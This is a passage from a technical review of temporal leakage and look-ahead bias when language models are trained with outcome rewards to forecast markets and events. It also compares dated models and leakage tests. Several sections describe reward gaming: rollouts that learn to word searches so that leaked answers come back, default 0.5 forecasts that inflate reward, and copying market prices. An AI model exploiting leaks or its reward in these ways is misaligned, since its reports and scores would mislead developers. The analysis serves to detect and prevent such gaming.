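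Yan and colleagues' published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If the company and date effects are ignored, the figures imply a correlation of about 0.56 between DatedGPT's two readings, a *β*₂ of 0.467 (close to the published 0.472), and a weight of about 0.22 on the clean reading. Running the test in reverse would therefore give the older models a premium of about 13 basis points over the 2024 model, and about 20 for the base PIT-4B. Foresight cannot explain either premium, because the older models' training text ends earlier.

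The forward premium is still about twice the reverse one, so the 2024 models have some real advantage, which could come from memory or from better reading. DatedGPT's average score on general benchmarks rises from 39.4 for the 2013 version to 41.8 for the 2024 version, though all versions were trained on the same number of tokens. Yan and colleagues argue that better training data are unlikely to explain the improvement, partly because PIT's clean versions performed about equally well from year to year after 2014. A more direct check would be to test both old and new versions on headlines from 2025. Neither was trained on those outcomes, so any remaining advantage of the 2024 version would have to come from something other than memory, such as better reading or more recent background knowledge.

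ChronoGPT shows no clear premium, which Yan and colleagues attribute to its generally weak performance. The base version's clean readings had essentially no relation to returns (t = 0.06). A model that cannot give a sensible answer from a headline may also be unable to use an outcome it has memorized, so the result does not show that ChronoGPT stored no outcomes. The paper reports ChronoGPT's premium as 0.0, but it appears to print zero wherever an estimate is not significant. For the instruction-tuned version, *β*₂ is 0.172 (t = 1.51), and the Sharpe ratio doubled when the 2024 model read the headlines, so there may be a premium that the test was too imprecise to detect.

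### Embeddings and prompted answers

Other tests found little benefit from later text. Kelly and colleagues used PIT-4B to turn news articles from 2014 to May 2020 into embeddings, the model's vector representations of text. A statistical procedure then used past returns to combine these into a portfolio. The final checkpoints, trained on text up to 2024, did no better than the dated ones. The portfolio from the instruction-tuned dated models earned 11.34% a year beyond what the returns of the final checkpoint's portfolio could explain. Tests of ChronoBERT by He and colleagues also found no clear benefit, and Brini found none for returns at any horizon from one day to one quarter.

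PIT-4B showed no benefit from later text in Kelly and colleagues' test but the largest premium in Yan and colleagues' test. Part of that premium is not foresight, but the tests also differ in method. Kelly and colleagues use the model's embeddings, while Yan and colleagues prompt it for answers. A procedure that works on embeddings must find a pattern that held in past returns and still holds for new ones, and memories of individual companies do not easily provide one. A prompted model can use what it remembers about the particular case. Outcome rewards score prompted answers, so Yan and colleagues' test is more relevant here.

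Brini did find that encoders trained on later calls retrieved better answers to questions about earlier ones, and that a dated language model using their search results also answered better. A dated model is therefore not enough to prevent look-ahead bias if an ordinary search engine chooses documents for the prompt. The same applies if the reward uses a modern model as a judge.

### Size and cost

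The dated models are small. On seven common-sense and language benchmarks, the 2024 version of PIT-4B averaged 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Google's similarly sized Gemma-3-4B. It scored about the same as Gemma-3-1B, which has a quarter of the parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where random guessing averages 25%, the 2024 version of the instruction-tuned DatedGPT scored 23.7%.

This limits their use for reinforcement learning, because GRPO can reinforce a good analysis only if some rollout contains one. DatedGPT and PIT-4B trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, while the news summaries that Sun and colleagues used for Trade-R1 ran to about 30,000 tokens. A developer would have to shorten such prompts or extend the models' context length first.

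Lower capability also makes comparisons with ordinary models hard to interpret. In He and colleagues' test of trading on news, ChronoGPT-Instruct had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with up to 1.76 for ordinary models. They conclude that at least 54% of the predictability remains without leakage. The other 46% reflects both look-ahead bias and ChronoGPT-Instruct's lower capability, since one of the ordinary models, Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, had trained on about 31 times as much text.

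Comparing versions of the same family avoids most of this problem because they have the same size and design. But differences in capability can still affect results far more than knowledge of later events. Instruction tuning raised DatedGPT's clean effect from 4.9 to 28.3 basis points and lowered PIT-4B's from 29.6 to 5.9. Both changes are several times larger than the 4.7 basis points from using the 2024 model. The result also applies only to models of that size. Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorize more, so the inflation could be greater in the models that developers would want to train.

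Pretraining took about 2,000 GPU-hours for each DatedGPT model, or 24,000 for all twelve. PIT-4B took about 28,000 GPU-hours on faster hardware, but that one run produced every checkpoint. For a leading commercial model, repeating pretraining for each cutoff would be extremely expensive. Brini cites a cheaper approach that keeps one dated model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, on text from before each decision date.

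### Rolling training

Dated models would let a developer reward forecasts of old outcomes without rewarding memory from pretraining. The developer could reward the model pretrained on text through the end of 2013 on outcomes from 2014, then switch to the model pretrained through the end of 2014 and reward it on outcomes from 2015. Kelly and colleagues use the same schedule, reading each year's news with the previous December's model, but they fit only the portfolio and leave the language model unchanged. If a developer instead trained the language model with GRPO, PIT-4B's checkpoints would allow twelve rounds, up to outcomes from 2025. ChronoGPT's checkpoints would reach back to 2000 and include the 2008 financial crisis, but ChronoGPT is a weaker model.

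The developer would have to decide what to carry from one round to the next. If each model is pretrained separately, as in DatedGPT, the updates from earlier rounds are lost and the last model learns from only one year of outcomes. Guo and colleagues' 3,807 training tasks cover 13 years, so one year would supply only about 290 on average. The developer could instead keep the rewarded model and pretrain it on the next year's text before the next round. The reward training would then accumulate, although the additional pretraining might undo some of it. The developer could also apply the rewards to an adapter and attach it to the next checkpoint, but the adapter might not work as well with parameters it was not trained with.

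Rewards can leak information too. Rewarding the 2013 model on outcomes from November 2014 gives it information from after the date of a question set in March 2014. If the market fell sharply in one week, rewarding "sell" for ten companies would also help the model answer correctly for an eleventh in the same week. Working through the questions once, in date order, would limit this leak. To remove it, the model that answers each question must have received rewards only for outcomes already known on the question's as-of date. With forecasts of 126 trading days, that means generating rollouts for half a year of questions before the first update, so many updates would use rollouts from an outdated version of the model.

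Training the same model on successive years of data is harder with loans because their outcomes take years to emerge. A developer could reward the 2013 model on five-year loans issued in 2014, whose outcomes run until 2019. But the model would then have learned something about defaults up to 2019, so using it on loans issued in 2015 would introduce look-ahead bias. Each round would have to start from a dated model that had not yet been trained on loan outcomes.

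Developers could also use dated models to test how leaked outcomes affect reward training. A developer could reward the 2018 and 2024 versions of DatedGPT on the same outcomes from 2019, then test both on outcomes from 2025. Only the 2024 version could have read the 2019 outcomes during pretraining. It would also know more about the years just before the test, so the developer should compare how much each version's score improved after the reward training. A larger improvement in the 2018 version would suggest that remembered outcomes had made the training less useful.

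## Training only on outcomes after the cutoff

Because dated models are small and weak, a developer may prefer to use an ordinary modern model and reward it only on questions that open and resolve after its training cutoff. The model's pretraining data then cannot contain the answers.

Every as-of date in the training set must come after the cutoff, so that the model can't earn reward by recalling outcomes. Every as-of date in the test set must come after the last rewarded outcome, because rewards also teach the model what happened, and it could recall that during the test. A study can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

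Published cutoffs are only approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It reported no such meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that it may have guessed, since in October the press was already discussing a visit. They advise using the release date instead, because a released model's parameters rarely change. Qwen3.5's cutoff is given only as 2026, so its release date is the only one precise enough to use.

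### Prediction-market questions in date order

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where traders buy and sell contracts on real events. For each question, they drew a random forecast date between its opening and scheduled close and put news headlines from before that date in the prompt. The reward was the negative Brier score. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 program-generated questions.

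Training used each question only once, in date order. Repeating the questions led to severe overfitting, because the model had already received a reward that depended on the answer. Outcome rewards can therefore teach a model to recall answers that were not in its pretraining data.

The test used 1,265 questions whose forecast dates all came after the last training question had resolved. The best system, which combined seven forecasts per question, had a Brier score of 0.190. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and the market price 0.151. A version trained with GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation, scored 0.192. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Future-as-Label* a 27% better Brier score from similar training of a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

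The Polymarket test is good evidence that training improved the forecasts, but weaker evidence about what the training reward measured. Turtel and colleagues give no dates for the training questions and do not state that they came after the model's cutoff. They also applied their strictest leak checks only to the test set. For example, they had another OpenAI model, o3, flag test questions whose headlines contained later information, but they did not check the training headlines this way. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction (2026)*, a survey, recommends that studies document both the model's cutoff and where their data came from, which would show whether the training questions came after the cutoff.

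### Searching during the rollout

*Do Your Own Research* meets the first condition. Its 2,113 training questions and 265 test questions, also from Polymarket, all have as-of dates and outcomes later than the release of the model it trains, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. About 34% of the training questions concern crypto or finance, and 40% concern politics. The researchers kept only questions with at least $5,000 of trading and a market price between 10% and 90% on the as-of date. This price rule does not use the outcome, unlike the selection by Guo and colleagues.

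The model gathers its own evidence over up to ten turns in each rollout. It can make three web searches, read pages, look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, and retrieve financial and economic series that stop at the as-of date. A blocklist excludes prediction-market sites, a date filter drops pages from after the as-of date and deletes lines that contain later facts, and Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, accepts or rejects each result. The reward is one minus the Brier score, or 0.55 if the rollout ends without a forecast.

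On the test questions, the trained model had an average Brier score of 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0.273 and 0.286 for three other commercial models. All five did worse than answering 0.5 every time, which would have scored 0.25, though *Do Your Own Research* presents the result as beating the frontier models. The market price scored 0.189, so the outcomes were at least partly predictable. On the 104 questions where the market was least decided, the trained model scored 0.274 and the market 0.232.

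The gap of 0.002 between the trained model and Opus 4.5 is also too small to rank them. If the difference between their scores on each question had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the average difference over 265 questions would have a standard error of 0.006.

Training did increase how often the model submitted a forecast, from 79% of questions to almost 100%, and it reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened.

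Neither improvement requires better foresight. A forecast of 0.5 receives a reward of 0.75 and no forecast receives 0.55, so a model that fails to answer 21% of the time can raise its average reward by 0.042 by answering 0.5 on those questions. An overconfident model can also reduce its calibration error by moving all its forecasts towards the middle. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigns each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope, and so is perfectly calibrated but has no idea who will win.

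The strict filters may have held all the models back. In one published rollout, Opus 4.5 had to forecast whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran. Two of its three searches returned nothing, and the filter rejected the Wikipedia page on the negotiations because it mentioned a date one week after the as-of date. After training, the model made 2.25 searches per rollout instead of 3.8. The researchers interpret this as greater discipline, but the model may also have learned that searching through these filters seldom helps.

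The second condition is less certain to hold. All test questions resolve after all training questions, but a question's as-of date can be up to 90 days before it resolves. So a model already rewarded on outcomes from June could be tested on a question asked as of May and resolved in July. Turtel and colleagues' rule for the Polymarket test prevents this because it compares the test's forecast dates with the dates of the training outcomes.

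### Forecasting before the outcome exists

*FutureWorld* uses no old outcomes. At 20:00 each day, its software gives the model 500 yes-or-no questions that should resolve the next day, such as questions about a city's weather. The model searches the web and makes four forecasts per question, and the software stores the complete rollouts. At 20:30 the next day, the software looks up the answers, computes the negative Brier scores and uses GRPO to update the model.

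The researchers ran this for eight days with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested the versions saved after each day on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved with more days of training.

Rewarding forecasts of events that have not happened yet is the strongest guarantee against temporal leakage, because no training text or search result can contain the outcome and no question writer can know it. It does not ensure that the reward measures the model's own judgment. *FutureWorld* lets the model search prediction-market sites, so some of the improvement could come from learning to find and copy the market's forecast. In *Do Your Own Research*, access to the market price improved the commercial models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times as much as training improved any score. Copying a current price isn't leakage, since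 a real forecaster could do it too, but a developer who wants an independent opinion would be rewarding the wrong behavior.

Training only on outcomes after the cutoff also reduces the amount of usable data. Over five days of observation, 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, and the software discards such questions. At that rate, eight days of training would yield rewards on about 2,600 questions. Discarding questions could also bias the training set. If companies in trouble tend to publish their results late, questions about bad results are more likely to be dropped.

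Forecasting further ahead would make the delay harder to manage. *FutureWorld* updates the model once between each forecast and its reward. On the same schedule, a forecast three months ahead would be followed by about 90 updates before its reward arrived. The paper leaves longer delays to future work.

A model trained only to forecast the next day's events may not learn to forecast a year ahead. Paleka and colleagues see a similar limit in any training that goes through events in date order. By the time the model reaches a question, it has learned from everything that resolved shortly before, so it only practises short-term forecasting.

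Ye and colleagues get more training out of each outcome by having the model forecast each event on several dates. Their base model, GLM-4.5-Air, was released on 28 July 2025, and they trained it on 3,965 tasks from 1,028 events, with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026. On events from March to May 2026, the best version reduced the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores are higher than the others in this section because they are sums of squared errors over all possible answers. Assigning equal probabilities to every answer would score 0.771. Training on several dates per event worked better than training on one.

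Forecasting the same event from several dates helps when outcomes are scarce, but four forecasts of one event still share a single outcome, so one surprise affects all four rewards. The order of the updates also matters. If the model were rewarded first for the forecast dated a week before the event, it would learn something about the outcome before making the forecast dated three months before.

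### Search results that pass the date filter

A clean cutoff does not stop leakage through search. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence on 393 resolved forecasting questions and told Google to return only pages from before each question opened (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*). For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

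They trace the leaks to several causes. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database first published in 2017 whose maintainers had added launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by omission. If a timeline of US–Iranian conflict up to 2025 mentions no war, the model can infer that the answer to a 2021 question about whether there would be one by 2024 is no.

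To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues gave the pages to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, for 93 questions from after its cutoff. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with only pages containing major leaks. A typical search would improve the score less, because they chose questions for which some page revealed the answer and removed the clean pages when testing the leaks.

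During training, the model can learn to look for such leaks. Suppose that in one of eight rollouts the model words its query so that the search returns a page with the answer. If the other seven make the same forecast without seeing the answer and that rollout scores better, its advantage is +2.65, and GRPO makes its query more likely. *Forecast-Dojo* instructs the model not to search for announcements of the outcome, but this reward encourages it to. In the TEMPO experiments, date-filtered search could even raise leakage.

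Filtering with a second model helps but does not remove every leak. In *OracleProto (2026)*, a framework for testing forecasting models, 137 of 10,000 sampled results (1.37%) still stated later facts after filtering. If each rollout read 20 filtered results and the leaks were spread at random, about 24% of rollouts and 89% of groups of eight rollouts would encounter at least one leak. Many of the leaked facts would be irrelevant to the question, so these percentages overstate the harm to the reward.

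The filter can also leak information. In the Iran example, Opus 4.5 learned from the error message that the page contained the date 18 June 2026. A model in training might learn that pages about a company are rejected more often when something important has happened to it. Returning the same message for every failed request would make this harder, but the model could still count the failures. Paleka and colleagues point out that the filter also removes updated pages whose original versions supported the wrong answer, which makes the forecaster look better than it would have with the original pages.

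Web searches leak less later information when the questions are newer. In El Lahib and colleagues' Google results, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025, presumably because website owners had had less time to change them. Training only on outcomes after the cutoff therefore also reduces this leakage. A frozen archive, such as the dated news collection that Ye and colleagues use, reduces it further because nobody can update the stored copies.

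A search engine restricted to old pages may still rank them using later knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues limited a search for "wuhan" to dates before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic, appeared prominently in the results. A search for "jan 6" before 2020 returned articles about US elections, although the attack on the Capitol happened in 2021. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word counts or with models trained on older text.

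Financial databases, like updated web pages, can replace original information with later revisions. In 2002 Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer contain the original figures. Cutting off a series at the as-of date removes later rows but can leave later corrections in the earlier ones.

### Questions that exist because of what happened

The choice of questions can leak the answer even if every document is clean. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died. A model that knows a developer selected only questions resolved by 2025 can therefore deduce that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of one published data set and 10% of another consist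 of questions that resolved early in this way.

The remedy is to keep only questions whose answer would be known by now, whatever it turned out to be. Turtel and colleagues did this for the test questions in the Polymarket study, but not for the training questions. They included a test question only if it was originally due to close by the time they built the data set.

The as-of date can also reveal the outcome. *Do Your Own Research* sets it 7 to 90 days before the question resolves. Suppose this means before the day the market actually settled, and the question is whether two companies will announce a merger by 31 December. If they don't, the market settles at the end of the year, so the as-of date falls between October and December. If they announce it on 1 June and the market settles that day, the as-of date falls between March and May. An as-of date in April would therefore reveal that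 the companies announced the merger. Counting back from the scheduled deadline would avoid this.

Questions written from later news are biased in another way, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One data set that Paleka and colleagues examined includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Even weak classifiers used such clues to answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set correctly. If generated training questions have this flaw, the model can earn reward by recognizing how a question came to be written, without remembering or forecasting the outcome.

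For companies, the bias tends to leave out failures. In another of the paper's examples, a company closes early in 2025. In 2024 an analyst could reasonably have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the answer would have been zero. A program that writes questions from 2025 news is unlikely to produce that question, because hardly anyone was still writing about the company. A model trained on the remaining questions sees too few failures and becomes too optimistic.

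### Answers inside summaries

Many systems give the forecaster a summary of the evidence, and that summary can contain the answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford thesis, rewarded small Qwen2.5 models for matching the Polymarket price instead of the eventual outcome. (Amit Levy is not the Levy who tested forecasts from anonymous accounts.) Each prompt included a summary from a Perplexity model with web access. The score was the negative cross-entropy between the market's probability and the model's, which is higher when they agree, and it could not fall below −5 on any question.

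In a note added in October 2026, Levy reports an audit of all 1,024 summaries, two for each of 512 questions. One contained the exact market price and seven contained a figure close to it, so 0.8% leaked the number the model had to predict. Four of the eight were among the shorter summaries used for the main results. Levy calculates that these four, each worth at most 5 points, could change the difference between two models' average scores by at most 5 × 4 / 512, or about 0.039. The trained models led Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, by 0.2 to 0.3.

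That bound divides by all 512 questions, but the thesis compares the models with Claude on the validation set, which is the last 128 according to the note. If all four leaks were among those 128, the bound would be 5 × 4 / 128, or about 0.156. Because this is still smaller than the lead and Claude received the same summaries, the leak is very unlikely to explain the result.

The thesis also includes a summary that looks like a worse leak. The question was whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. The summary, written in October, stated that the market must have resolved to "yes", and the model answered 100% when the market price was 0.6%. Levy correctly argues that this was not leakage in this design, because the as-of date and the price were also from October. But if a developer used the same summary with an as-of date in June and rewarded the outcome, it would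 be a misleading leak, and the model would lose reward for relying on it.

A summarizing model can leak information about an outcome without stating it. If its training data includes the news that a company lost a lawsuit, it may give the lawsuit more space when summarizing an annual report from before the loss. Checking summaries for later dates would not catch this, so the summarizer's training cutoff should also come before the as-of date.

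### How soon financial outcomes arrive

The amount of data this design leaves depends mainly on the kind of outcome. Suppose a model comes out on 1 January, and on 1 October its developer wants to reward its forecasts about 500 companies and 10,000 one-year loans issued in January.

| Outcome | Wait for each answer | Answers available on 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| Next-day share return | One trading day | About 94,000 |
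| Quarterly earnings | Up to several months | About 1,500 |
| Default within a year | One year | No complete set |

Daily returns are plentiful but noisy. An analyst who correctly calls about 55% of moves with even odds would need about 1,600 independent outcomes before the improvement in the average Brier score reached two standard errors. The 94,000 returns come from only about 188 trading days, and shares tend to move together, so they contain much less information than 94,000 independent outcomes would. Rewarding forecasts of returns relative to the market would remove some of this shared movement.

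Earnings are easier to predict from evidence, but each company reports only four times a year. Training and test periods are also hard to separate when questions take months to resolve, as in the study of company filings by Turtel and colleagues. The study used 6,109 questions about 1,953 companies, all based on 2024 filings. The researchers trained on filings from before 7 November and tested on later ones. But a question from an October filing may not have resolved until 2025, so the rewards could have taught the model about events after the test's as-of dates. Preventing this would have required a gap between the two sets of filings as long as the longest forecast.

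Their model's Brier score improved from 0.238 to 0.198 after training. Always answering with the share of "yes" outcomes in the training set would have scored 0.224, so learning how often such risks materialize could account for about a third of the improvement. On the 68 test questions about revenue and sales, the score worsened from 0.248 to 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. The score improved most on mergers and other strategic decisions, from 0.298 to 0.217.

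Loan defaults cause the most trouble. If 2% of the 10,000 loans default over the year at an even rate, about 150 will have defaulted by 1 October. The other 9,850 will still be open, apart from any repaid early. Training only on resolved loans would therefore mean training almost entirely on defaults, and, as in the Queen Elizabeth example, the model could get nearly the full reward by always forecasting 100%. The developer has to either wait until January for all the loans to resolve, which would still yield only about 200 defaults, or ask about a shorter period, such as whether the borrower will miss a payment in the next month.

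Turtel and colleagues had a language model answer each question from the same company's later filings. But a company that defaults may stop filing, so the default would not appear in its filings and could wrongly be labeled "no". Court records or a rating agency's list of defaults would be a safer source.

Waiting for outcomes can also reintroduce leakage. By the time the outcomes of a set of five-year loans are known, the developer will probably want to train a newer model, whose pretraining text may cover most of those five years. Developers can collect new daily returns within weeks of each model's release, but they may never have long-term default data that falls entirely after the newest model's cutoff.

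Using a market price as the target, as Levy did, would remove the wait for outcomes. His models learned from prices, but when he rewarded other models on actual outcomes, they ended up answering 50% to every question. He attributes this to noise in the outcomes, though he later acknowledged that dividing by the standard deviation had weakened those experiments. For a corporate bond, the developer could use the extra yield over government debt as a daily measure of default risk. That extra yield also includes compensation for bearing the risk, so it overstates expected losses. Most household loans have no market price. A model trained on market prices also gets no reward for predicting a default that the market has missed.

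## Testing a trained model on dates it has not seen

A developer who can't wait for enough new outcomes to train a model may still be able to wait for enough to test it. The developer then trains the model on old outcomes, which it may remember, and tests its forecasts of events that happen after training. Even if training rewarded recall, recall can't produce a good score on those events.

A test on unseen dates is valid only if every as-of date falls after the newest data used in any stage of training, including instruction tuning, demonstrations and rewards. The model's parameters must stay frozen during the test, and every tool must return only what was available on the as-of date. The model's score must also be compared with that of a simple baseline, because a model can score well on easy questions without much skill.

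*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that evaluated trading systems built on language models. Only 50 reported splitting their data by date, so that the test period comes after the training period. Such a split is a weaker safeguard than testing on dates the model has not seen, because the base model's pretraining text may still cover both periods.

### Stated and measured cutoffs

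Some developers never publish a cutoff. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) lists cutoffs for twelve models, with "Not Disclosed" for all four Qwen3 models. Asking a model for its cutoff is not a reliable substitute. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, but OpenAI had declared July 2024. The model's answers to dated questions suggested that its reliable knowledge ended in September 2023.

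*FinCutBench* measures a model's cutoff with 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about financial facts that became public that month. The model answers without documents or tools. The researchers fit a curve to its monthly accuracy that starts at a high level, declines and then stays at a low level. The measured cutoff is the first month at the low level.

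| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | 15 October 2025 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | None | April 2025 | 16 February 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | No decline found | 2 March 2026 |

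A test of Sol that began in March 2026, just after its stated cutoff, would include months that Sol's training data still partly covered. When researchers gave Sol only a company and a quarter and asked for earnings per share, its answer was within five cents or 10% of the actual figure for 87% of results published before its accuracy began to decline, and for 31% of those published after its boundary. Some answers after the boundary would fall within that margin even without any knowledge of the results.

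A model's training data can extend past its measured knowledge boundary. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge, which matches the measured boundary, but the model's training data run to July 2025. A test that began in March 2025 could therefore include outcomes described in that data. Qwen3.5-4B showed no decline, probably because it had learned too little about any month for the method to work.

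The release date is safer, but it can exclude usable test data. For Qwen3.5-397B, it rules out about ten months after the measured boundary, but including those months would mean relying on an estimate that can miss individual facts. Paleka and colleagues note that even the release date is not safe if a company later updates the system prompt its product gives the model. Anthropic's chat service reportedly told a Claude model with a November 2024 cutoff that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025.

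### AURA's training and test

Guo and colleagues train their AURA models, which have 8 and 30 billion parameters, on outcomes that end in 2023. The test begins just after Qwen3's release and has 396 tasks, with as-of dates up to 30 June 2026. In the test environment, BETA, a model has eleven tools for looking up prices, indicators, rankings and about 2.1 million news articles, all restricted to what was available at the close of the as-of date.

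Leakage is harder to rule out for one external tool, which AURA can use to replace part of its earlier work with a summary. Guo and colleagues do not say what produces the summary. If a newer language model does, later events in its training data could influence what the summary keeps.

Guo and colleagues began training with imitation of the teacher model that knew the realized returns. They removed 512 of its 4,420 demonstrations for containing future information and another 277 for unreasonable forecasting. Together, the two filters raised the 8B model's validation score from 38.12 to 42.35. The score was 39.58 when the model instead learned from only the correct forecasts of a teacher that did not know the returns.

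Removing stated future facts does not remove their influence on the teacher model's choices. A teacher with information that a share fell can select the one negative article among twenty positive ones. The student then learns to treat such articles as decisive, although on a new date it cannot identify which article will matter.

The model may also have learned the answers from the demonstrations. Guo and colleagues list a single pool of 3,807 tasks for imitation and reinforcement learning. If the two stages share tasks, the model first copies a successful forecast for a particular stock and date, then earns a reward for repeating it. It could recall the answer from the demonstration even if the answer was not in its pretraining data.

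The second stage used the reward described earlier, which scores a forecast's size only if its direction is right. It also subtracted 0.1 whenever the model's working text filled more than 70% of the available space. Guo and colleagues trained the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second network, the critic, predicts the reward at each step. PPO reinforces steps that lead to more reward than the critic predicted. It raised the 8B model's test score from 40.7 to 47.0, while GRPO raised it only to 41.4.

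GRPO makes no update on a question that every rollout answers from memory, but PPO still reinforces those rollouts if they earn more than the critic predicted. Easily recalled outcomes like Kodak's could therefore have more influence under PPO, at least until the critic learns to predict the high reward.

### The size of the forecasts

On the test tasks, the 30B model's score rose from 27.4 to 46.3 after imitation and to 54.7 after reinforcement learning. The outcome reward therefore contributed 8.4 of the 27.3 points gained. Without the demonstrations, reinforcement learning raised the 8B model's score only from 24.0 to 25.3.

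Guo and colleagues attribute 79% of the improvement to the size of the forecasts. The 30B model's forecasts were typically 0.18 times as large as the actual moves before training and 0.86 times as large after. When the direction was right, the agreement between forecast and actual size rose from 40.3 to 69.8 on a 100-point scale. The model got the direction right on 67.9% of tasks before training and 78.3% after.

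A forecaster with little information should make small forecasts if asked for the expected return, although Guo and colleagues treat the small forecasts as a weakness. Suppose a share has a 55% chance of rising 5% and a 45% chance of falling 5%. Its expected return is 0.5%, but under the reward a forecast of +0.5% scores 0.10 on average, while a forecast of +5% scores 0.55. The reward therefore trains the model to predict how far the share might move, and an investor who read AURA's forecasts as expected returns would take far too much risk.

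The size of a price move is also easier to forecast than its direction, because volatile shares tend to stay volatile and prices move further over longer periods. Multiplying all the untrained 8B model's forecasts by one constant raised its score from 24.0 to 31.6. Using a separate constant for each forecast length raised it to 34.2, which is 10 of the 23 points that training added.

The rest of the gain required information about individual tasks. When Guo and colleagues shuffled the trained 8B model's forecasts among tasks of the same length, its score fell from 47.0 to 28.3 and its direction accuracy from 72.1% to 51.2%. Training also improved how the model interpreted evidence. When both models used the evidence the trained 8B model had retrieved, the untrained model scored 31.23 and the trained one 44.57.

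### All 412 candidates

Guo and colleagues selected the tasks behind these figures partly by their outcomes, which favours any model that takes the evidence at face value. They also report scores on all 412 candidates for the last test period, March to June 2026. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Model | 130 selected tasks | All 412 candidates | 282 rejected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
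| AURA 30B | 54.23 | 35.17 | 26.4 |
| Momentum rule | 42.48 | 28.33 | 21.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 38.61 | 26.55 | 21.0 |
| AURA 8B | 46.52 | 25.91 | 16.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.17 | 25.25 | 20.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.09 | 19.27 | 15.2 |

The 30B model still leads, but the 8B model falls below the momentum rule. The rule may be too easy to beat. Suppose returns are normally distributed, and a forecaster who knows each share's volatility always predicts a move of 0.8 standard deviations and picks the direction at random. The forecaster's size agreement would average about 67, and since half the directions would be right, the score would be about 33.

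The 30B model's score of 35.17 is only slightly higher. Even if the 412 tasks were independent, the score would have a standard error of nearly 2 points. In practice, someone guessing direction by coin toss would probably score somewhat less than 33, because real volatility is uncertain. Even so, the result is weak evidence that the model can forecast direction on unselected tasks. Guo and colleagues could settle the question by reporting the model's direction accuracy on all the candidate tasks. They also give no scores for the untrained models on this set, so the gain from training is known only for the selected tasks.

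The test shows that training improved performance on some unseen dates, and recall of the test outcomes cannot explain the improvement. But the test does not measure how much of the training reward came from recall. The model could have learned the typical size of share price moves from 2011 to 2023 while also earning reward for remembering whether prices rose or fell, and the test score would reflect only what it learned about size.

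The 8B model scored 48.07 on validation tasks and 47.04 on the test. If the validation tasks came from the training years, the small gap would suggest that recall adds little to the score, but Guo and colleagues do not date them. Even with dates, the comparison would be ambiguous, because tasks from different periods can differ in difficulty. Asking the Qwen3 models to recall the direction of each training outcome before training them on the tasks would be a more direct check.

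### Why the comparison models got worse

AURA's scores fell by 2 to 3 points from the first of the three test periods to the last, while the three commercial and open-weight models that Guo and colleagues used for comparison fell by 15 to 45. GLM-5.3's published scores imply an average of about 64 over the first two periods, compared with about 55 for AURA 30B, before it fell to 28 in the third. AURA's overall lead over GLM-5.3, 54.7 to 52.4, therefore depends entirely on the last period.

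Memory could explain the decline. All outcomes from the first period were known by about 1 April, and the comparison models came out between June and August 2026, so their training text may have covered many of those outcomes. Some outcomes from the third period were not known until the end of September, after the models had been released. But the models' legitimate background knowledge would also have been more current for the earlier periods, and the market may have changed in a way that hurt their performance.

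The tasks probably did not become harder overall, since neither AURA's score nor the momentum rule's fell much. This is not conclusive, because for every period Guo and colleagues selected tasks in which the evidence pointed to the correct outcome, which could have kept the momentum rule's score steady even if the market changed. Per-period scores for the untrained Qwen3 models, which were released before all three periods, would help separate the effects of market changes from those of memory.

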